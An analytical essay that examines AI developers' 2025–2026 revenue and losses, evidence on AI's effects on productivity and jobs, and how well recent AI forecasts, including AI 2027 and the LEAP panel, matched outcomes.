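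A growing company's annualised revenue is higher than its actual revenue over the past year. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the whole year at only about $4.6 billion. Annualised figures can also be misreported. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's at $50 billion, well below what people had believed. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says the discrepancy fed speculation about a bubble.

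Quarterly accounts provide firmer figures. Anthropic had to publish its results before it could sell shares to the public, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes results up to the end of September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion. The two companies' combined revenue was about $27 billion in three months, an annual rate of about $108 billion, so Epoch AI's estimate for the summer was about right.

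Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. If the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80. Anthropic's revenue lead is therefore somewhat smaller than it looks.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though that quarterly rate would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to almost 50% over the same period.

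How much revenue growth shows about the pace of AI progress depends on why sales are growing. You and Bye distinguish progress, where better models win new business, from diffusion, where more people start using existing models. If models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would probably keep rising for a while. They also suggest that coding agents became good enough for many buyers in late 2025, which could have produced a one-off burst of sales, as ChatGPT did in 2023. Revenue growth is good evidence of fast deployment but a poor measure of how fast capabilities are improving at the time.

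### How a company can sell more and lose more

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show that its sales rose sharply but its spending rose by even more. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from leaked audited documents. Zitron is a fierce critic of the industry, but he says the Financial Times verified the figures.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
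|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold, beating the company's own target, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). But its costs rose by $21.5 billion, while its revenue rose by $9.4 billion.

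After paying its cost of revenue, which is roughly what a company spends to provide the service it sells, OpenAI kept 43 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2025, up from 28 cents in 2024. It still lost money because it spent more on research and development, mostly on future models, than it received from all its customers. The 43 cents is only a rough guide because companies have some freedom in how they classify costs.

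A developer's annual losses can grow even if every model pays for itself. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $2 billion the next year, after running costs. In that same year the developer spends $4 billion on a successor, so it reports a loss of $2 billion. If the successor earns $8 billion while the next model costs $16 billion, the loss grows to $8 billion, even though each of the first two models earned twice what it cost to develop.

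An investor can't easily tell from an AI developer's annual accounts whether its models will earn back their cost, because that depends on future sales of the newest and most expensive model. The developer also can't simply stop spending and collect the profits, because its customers may leave for a rival with a better model.

Headlines about these companies often give the net loss, which is misleading here. Anthropic's net loss was $42 billion in 2025, but about $34 billion of that was an accounting charge for a rise in the estimated value of financing that could turn into shares. The loss was so big partly because investors thought the company was worth more. Its operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $8.06 billion.

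### Anthropic comes close to breaking even

Anthropic's finances changed a lot during 2026. The table combines figures from Rijo, from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and from the investor research site Sacra. The first-quarter figures are published totals minus later quarters.

| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
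| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |

In 2025 Anthropic took in about 63 cents for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. In every quarter since the start of 2026, it has taken in more than it spent on them. Sacra points out that this spending covers more than answering customers' requests.

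Anthropic slipped back into an operating loss in the third quarter, mainly because it rented $5 billion of compute at short notice and recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Compute rented at short notice costs considerably more than compute under long contracts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that without stock-based pay and the donation charges, the company had a 15% profit margin, down from 19% the quarter before. Stock-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, so the fairest summary is that Anthropic roughly broke even.

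OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. The loss was slightly larger than the second quarter's $10.1 billion, but smaller as a share of revenue.

Both results depend on demand continuing to grow. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Tully found that 70% of the value of seven contracts, worth $630 billion in total, is non-cancellable. But many of the company's largest customers have no long-term contracts and could leave, and two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

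Anthropic does have funds to draw on. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that its November share sale raised a record $81.3 billion.

### The argument from scarce profits

Gary Marcus and other sceptics argue that if AI were as useful as its champions say, companies would be making a lot of money from it. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings (2026) use financial figures to make a version of this argument and to answer the common reply that Amazon and Uber also lost money for years. In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60. Those rates were more than double Uber's in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. OpenAI lost about three-quarters as much money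 in one year as Uber did in eight years.

The comparison soon became outdated for Anthropic, whose operating loss over the first nine months of 2026 was about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's adjusted loss was still $1.09 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Sceptics can no longer say that nobody has found a way to cover the costs of a frontier model, but they can say that Anthropic's success doesn't carry over to OpenAI.

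Bernstein and Cummings also calculate how fast AI revenue must grow to justify the investments of the large cloud companies, which build most of the data centres. Several independent estimates agree that these companies need an additional $2.4–3.0 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030, about five or six times their current AI revenue on the most generous definition. Reaching that in four years would take growth of roughly 50–57% a year. A stricter starting point is the estimate, quoted by You and Bye, that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. From there, revenue would have to almost double every year until 2030.

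AI revenue has recently grown faster than either rate, but no industry near this size has sustained such growth. Bernstein and Cummings expect AI to generate trillions in profits eventually, but later than the investments require. The argument is therefore strong on whether investors will get their money back on time, but much weaker on what the models can do.

Profits can lag capability for reasons that have little to do with whether the technology works. One reason is that developers spend the proceeds on the next model, as OpenAI did, and another is competition. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief - October 8, 2026*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. A developer with a clearly better model can charge a lot for it, but only until a competitor offers something similar for less. Lower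 prices for new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

When prices fall like this, most of the benefit goes to users. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations over the previous half-century. Airlines and farmers have transformed the world without being especially profitable, and AI developers could do the same.

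Revenue can also grow faster than usefulness. A firm testing an agent pays for every attempt, including those it discards, and may keep paying for a year before it knows whether the experiment was worthwhile. Bernstein and Cummings report that businesses still seem unsure of the return, and that some, such as AT&T, are moving work to free open-source models.

Some of the money also circulates among companies that own parts of each other. Zitron's documents show that two of OpenAI's investors, SoftBank and Microsoft, paid it $1.17 billion in 2025, about 9% of its revenue. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than its total revenue. These payments aren't improper, but if one big company gets into trouble, others will lose both a customer and an investment.

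### What customers get for their money

Anthropic's filing gives indirect evidence that customers find its product useful. Its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September. This measure usually compares what last year's customers pay now, counting those who left as paying nothing, with what they paid then, so the same customers were spending about nine times as much. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900. Companies rarely increase their spending ninefold on a tool that plainly doesn't work, but they might on one whose benefits they haven't measured.

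The best-known evidence on the other side is the claim that 95% of company AI projects produce no return. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by researchers at NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

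The headline doesn't describe what the researchers found. For AI tools built for a specific task, 60% of organisations had looked into them, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never tried anything. Among those that ran a pilot,

success rate = 5% / 20% = 25%

General-purpose chatbots did better, with 40% of organisations reporting successful use.

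Success was also hard to establish. The researchers counted a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone half an hour a week might not qualify, and a firm that had measured nothing would probably count as having no return. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations, that is about three, and with so few cases the true share could be from about 1% to 16%. The report also recommends buying systems that remember and learn, which is close to what the researchers' own project works on.

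In the first half of 2025, most firms that had looked at specialised AI tools had not got them working with a visible effect on their financial results. Employees at most companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, but any gains from those would not have been counted as a return on a company project.

In two large surveys, most executives reported no gains from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, February 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had affected neither their employment nor their productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In PwC's survey of chief executives, published in January 2026, 56% said AI had brought neither higher revenue nor lower costs,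 and 12% said it had brought both.

These are opinions, and executives may not know. Those in the February study used AI themselves for an average of only an hour and a half a week. But their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had already transformed ordinary business by the start of 2026. They are weaker evidence about later that year, since Anthropic earned several times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025.

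Official figures on adoption are lower. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a very large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had rose from under 4% in September 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. It jumped to roughly 18% late that year, mostly because the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services.

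Firm size helps explain the gap between 18% and 70%. Most American businesses have only a few employees, and the Census figure gives every business equal weight, while surveys of executives tend to reach larger firms. Neither number measures how much a firm uses AI, and a firm can count as a user if one employee occasionally asks a chatbot to polish an email.

### Productivity, jobs and wages

If workers really save time with AI, as many of the randomised trials found, one might expect national productivity to be rising quickly. A rough calculation shows why it might not be:

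gain in productivity = share of work done with AI × saving on that work

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025. If AI saved a quarter of the time on those tasks, the whole economy would gain 1.4%. Spread over three years, that is less than half a percentage point a year, and American productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons. If AI instead helped with 30% of work and halved the time it took, the gain would be 15%, which would show up clearly in the statistics.

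Weak national effects up to 2025 are therefore to be expected even if the favourable trials were right. They are strong evidence only against the claim that AI had already changed the economy. Todd, who thinks most people have underestimated AI, agrees that it has had no large effect on output or employment so far.

Some economists think they can see the start of an AI-driven rise in productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. He relied partly on early figures for the last quarter. A single good year is also weak evidence about AI, because productivity can rise for a year when output recovers or firms stop hiring.

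Administrative records show what happened to particular workers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to matter, including programmers, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, then compared changes in both between workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that hadn't.

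The study found no effect on pay or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 1%. Users reported saving around 3% of their working time, much less than in most trials. This is some of the best evidence that early chatbots changed little, partly because it doesn't rely on workers' opinions about whether their pay rose. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before useful agents existed.

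Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a different pattern among young American workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used data from the payroll company ADP. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, even allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay hardly changed, so firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners.

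AI is a plausible cause, since the fall was concentrated in jobs where people use it to replace work rather than to assist with it. But the fall began at about the time ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have reorganised around it. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies were already cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Yale's Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the American workforce was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived.

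The Danish and American results don't strictly contradict each other. An average over workers of all ages can hide a drop in hiring among the youngest, especially in a country with different employment rules. Neither study shows a broad rise in pay or output among people who use AI.

### The productivity J-curve

These results may mean that AI does less than its champions claim. People would then be saving a little time, spending some of it checking the output, and not using the rest to get more done. It may also be that AI is useful, but firms need years to reorganise before they benefit.

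Supporters of the second reading usually cite electricity, a case the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about another two decades to reach half. Many early adopters replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and build cheaper single-storey factories.

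Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* why such changes can make productivity look worse at first. Official statistics count a new machine as investment, but mostly don't count the work of redesigning jobs and training staff:

measured productivity = (total output − uncounted investment) / labour and capital used

Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million worth of services a year. The firm moves 10 of them to redesign its work around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although those 10 employees have been building something valuable. The next year they return to their jobs, the new process works, and the firm produces $11.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 28%, although the real improvement over the starting point is 15%. A graph of measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

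The three economists corrected American figures for uncounted investment related to computers and software, and estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official level. The size of the correction depends on assumptions about how much this investment is worth, because nobody observes it directly.

Both readings predict the same national statistics for now, so those statistics can't show which is right. Their predictions differ for firms that adopted AI early and then reorganised. If the J-curve is right, these firms should at first do slightly worse than similar firms without AI, then pull ahead by a margin that grows over time. Firms that bought the same tools without changing how they work should gain much less. If AI does little, even early adopters that reorganised thoroughly should show no lasting lead.

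Well-run firms are more likely to adopt new technology, so a fair test has to account for this. Researchers would need to compare firms whose performance was following the same trend before adoption, or persuade a company with many branches to reorganise a randomly chosen half of them.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines an older kind of AI, using Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers between 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell after firms adopted AI, with larger losses at older firms, but the firms that came through this period later grew faster than their competitors. This fits the J-curve well, in which performance drops before it improves. But AI that inspects parts or schedules maintenance is quite different from a language model, and the factories that recovered may have been better managed all along.

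The J-curve also needs a deadline, because otherwise its defenders can explain away any disappointing result by asking for more time. Electricity took about forty years to raise productivity, partly because firms had to wait for old factories to wear out. Agents need no new buildings, so it is reasonable to expect a shorter delay. If firms that reorganised around agents in 2026 have no measurable lead by about 2030, the simpler explanation, that the agents weren't very useful to them, will be much more plausible.

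Fast progress could make even that test harder to interpret. A firm that redesigned its customer service around the chatbots of 2024 may have to redesign it again for the agents of 2026, and go through a second dip before it has recovered from the first. But much of the delay exists because AI can do only parts of a job, and managers have to rearrange the rest around it. The systems that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027 could take over whole jobs and do much of the reorganising themselves. If they arrive on time, the wait for results should be far shorter than it was for electricity, at least in work that people do at a computer.

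## Recent forecasts checked against outcomes

It is too early to check the AI Futures Project's date of 2027, but many other recent forecasts can already be checked. In the 1960s, researchers who predicted human-level AI usually chose years that nobody could check for decades. Since 2022, organisers of surveys and tournaments have asked hundreds of people for predictions that can be checked within a few years.

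### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a date, a rule for what will count as the answer, and a number, either a probability or an estimate with a range. For example, 22 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined estimate of 42.4% for *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, turned out to be 40.7%.

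For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The writer Benjamin Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by December 2027. AI solved it in 2026, so his score is 0.93², or about 0.86. If AI had failed, he would have scored about 0.005. One bad score proves little, because events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14, so a fair test requires many questions.

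Forecasts given as ranges can be judged by how often the outcome falls inside them. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low and guessed over 100 hours. METR reported in November that models had finished week-long tasks, which suggests a result near the top of her January range or above it.

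Predictions without probabilities are harder to judge, because the same share of hits is more impressive for bold predictions than for safe ones. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next year, has graded 69 of its own and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

### What AI researchers expected

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest, in December 2024, reached more than 1,000 people who had published at top conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

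The error was large, but a median date doesn't show how much probability people gave to earlier years. For the previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The researchers' combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, so they considered the earlier date unlikely but possible.

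The wording of a question can matter even more than the year it is asked. Grace and colleagues got a median forecast of 2047 when they asked when machines would outperform people at every task, but 2116 when they asked about the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year gap may be because respondents expected slow deployment. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, note that different wordings of the same question can also move answers by 10 to 15 years. A date for "human-level AI" that depends so much on wording is a poor basis for planning, whichever side cites it.

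### The LEAP panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a more regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It compares the forecasts of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so they gave their forecasts some thought.

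Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and reviewed its forecasts, including his own, in October 2026.

| LEAP question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
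| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours (medians of the three groups) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All five forecasts were too low. But Todd picked the questions and scored himself, and he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that almost everyone was too cautious supports his own view. He does acknowledge that two of his five formal forecasts fell outside his range, both because they predicted much slower progress than occurred. His revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high.

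Other sources support several rows of the table. Epoch AI gives nearly the same FrontierMath score for the end of 2025, and the two companies' third-quarter accounts imply annual revenue of about $108 billion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) confirms the time horizons, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

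The time-horizon forecasts also suggest what went wrong. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year would take 1.18 doublings in 255 days, or one every 216 days, close to the seven-month trend since 2019. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, the record would have reached about 5.8 hours.

Todd and Cotra made a milder version of the same mistake. Both were unsure whether the faster recent trend would last, so they chose forecasts between it and the older trend. This was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued. Todd adds that he misread low benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small gain, when it is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

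The panel did better on the economy. Most forecasters correctly expected no visible effect on GDP or employment by now. They deserve some credit, but "no big change" is usually a safe forecast over 18 months. It will be more impressive if it holds to 2030. Economists, AI company employees and top forecasters each gave a median forecast of about 2.5% annual US growth by 2030, only slightly above the usual official projections, while also expecting substantial advances in AI.

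Some of LEAP's published numbers are less reliable than others. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that one question asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. LEAP published the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A panellist who was certain progress would be slow, but expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid", would have answered 25%. The error doesn't affect the benchmark and revenue questions.

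### Forecasters who did better

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too broad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Best score |
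|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their FrontierMath forecast makes the LEAP panel look worse, because they made it months earlier and still predicted a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd later predicted for the end of 2026.

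Even these enthusiasts badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but even tripling the correct one would have produced a forecast of only about $19 billion. They also overestimated public concern. They forecast that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

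LEAP's results are similar to those of an older tournament on risks to humanity, which 169 superforecasters and specialists entered in 2022. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, so skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently didn't help much with AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025.

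### Company leaders' claims about code, jobs and general intelligence

Todd concludes that leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, even though they are raising money and so have an obvious reason to exaggerate. In Todd's view, readers would have done well to assume that anything these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This conclusion fits some of the leaders' claims better than others.

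In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. That October he said the 90% figure was true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. It had not come true for programmers worldwide by his deadline. He hadn't said which programmers he meant or how the forecast should be judged, so he and his critics could both claim to be right.

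OpenAI's Sam Altman did better in a June 2025 essay. He predicted that agents able to "do real cognitive work" would arrive that year (Washington Times, 2025), a modest claim because coding agents already existed. He also expected systems that could produce new insights to arrive in 2026, and that year's mathematical results support that prediction. He suggested that robots might do useful tasks in the real world in 2027, which cannot be checked yet.

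Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. Nothing close to that has happened, though his forecast runs until 2030. Hiring of young programmers and customer service staff has fallen, but the drop is far smaller than the losses he warned of, and AI may not be the main cause.

Among forecasts already due, predictions of general intelligence have the worst record. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. At the end of 2025, models failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Amodei said in 2023 that a model that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation was two to three years away, and models of 2025 arguably met that standard. A reader's comment on Todd's article, *The case for AGI by 2030*,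 complains that Amodei had predicted something like general AI, which is a higher standard than the one he set.

Anthropic's official forecast is more demanding. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company as telling the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood was sceptical. The forecast period still has a few months to run. The proofs of 2026 show that models can do historic work in mathematics, but METR found in October that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the core of Anthropic's model training.

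Champions outside the companies have a mixed record too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted general AI by 2027 in a widely read 2024 essay. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a two-year scorecard with the same title, grades eight of the essay's main predictions. It rates three as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

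### Scoring the AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues filled *AI 2027* with numbers, which makes it unusually easy to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast events have moved compared with the story:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time it took in reality

OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025, when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The increase took six months instead of two, about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was higher than predicted, at about $20 billion at the end of the year instead of $18 billion. The scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

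Progress across all the numbers was estimated at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI automates its own development during 2027, 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 to 49 months and happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first to keep those seven from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. One result also depended on an error in a graph the authors had published. Growth in 80% time horizons was 0.66 times the pace of the line on that graph but 1.04 times the pace of the corrected line.

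By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Todd notes that the scenario had the biggest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the update also lists failed predictions. China hasn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario had it do in mid-2026. A survey measure of public attention to AI has also shown no rise, which Lifland and his coauthors call their biggest error.

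This is a good record for a detailed scenario, even allowing for self-grading by its authors, but it covers the part that was easier to predict. The scenario mostly continues existing trends through 2025 and 2026, while its account of 2027 depends on AI taking over research and progress then speeding up dramatically. Revenue and benchmarks advancing at 80% of the predicted pace can't show that this will happen.

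### The sceptics' predictions

Fewer sceptics have made dated predictions, but Gary Marcus published a list of them at the start of 2025. His predictions for the year included no artificial general intelligence, modest or no profits from AI models, and continuing problems with reliability. All of them came true, although few forecasters had expected general AI that soon. He also thought the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose sharply.

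Marcus's clearest miss was about mathematics. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the kind of progress that followed. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". He gave no probability, but the phrase is hard to read as more than a few per cent.

A better test of Marcus's views is his unresolved bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, and Claude's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that AI can already do this or is close. Others, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, seem much further off and will need human judges.

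Rodney Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year. He usually predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so he can be wrong only if it happens sooner. He gave 2022 for a driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a major American city, and 2032 for one that takes passengers anywhere within its service area. Waymo was offering the second kind to the public in San Francisco by 2024, so he was at least eight years too pessimistic, unless the help its cars get from remote workers means they don't count as driverless.

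Brooks was much more accurate about how slowly the cars would spread. He expected driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028, and Waymo was in 14 cities in September 2026. Executives who had promised a million robotaxis by 2020 did far worse. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster on the LEAP panel reasons much as Brooks does. He compares capability to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with regulation in each.

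The sceptics' forecasts have therefore been good on profits, reliability and the spread of physical machines, but poor on models' mathematical ability. The record is too short to rank individuals. Marcus and Brooks mostly predicted that things wouldn't happen, which is the safer prediction for most one-year questions, and the company leaders mostly left out the details that would make their claims easy to score.

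### The November 2026 revisions

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for general AI was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, then 2028. In December 2025, the group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than before, according to its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The press treated this as a retreat, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected superintelligence in 2034.

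In the spring, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median forecast for the "automated coder" had moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up. By August, his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

In November Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027. In August even Kokotajlo, the most confident of them, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They say their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they read as showing that AI had already sped up progress 1.7-fold, about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Even in the most aggressive version of their own models, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

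The group then tried several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027, but it was later when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

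The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because these methods draw on much of the same evidence, from a single year at a single company, so one error could shift most of them together. METR's estimate was also uncertain, and much of the evidence behind it isn't public. Lifland and colleagues couldn't work out why their model had been wrong, so it's hard to know how far to trust its next forecast. They were right to change their minds, because an event they had considered very unlikely seems to have happened, but the size of the change is harder to justify.

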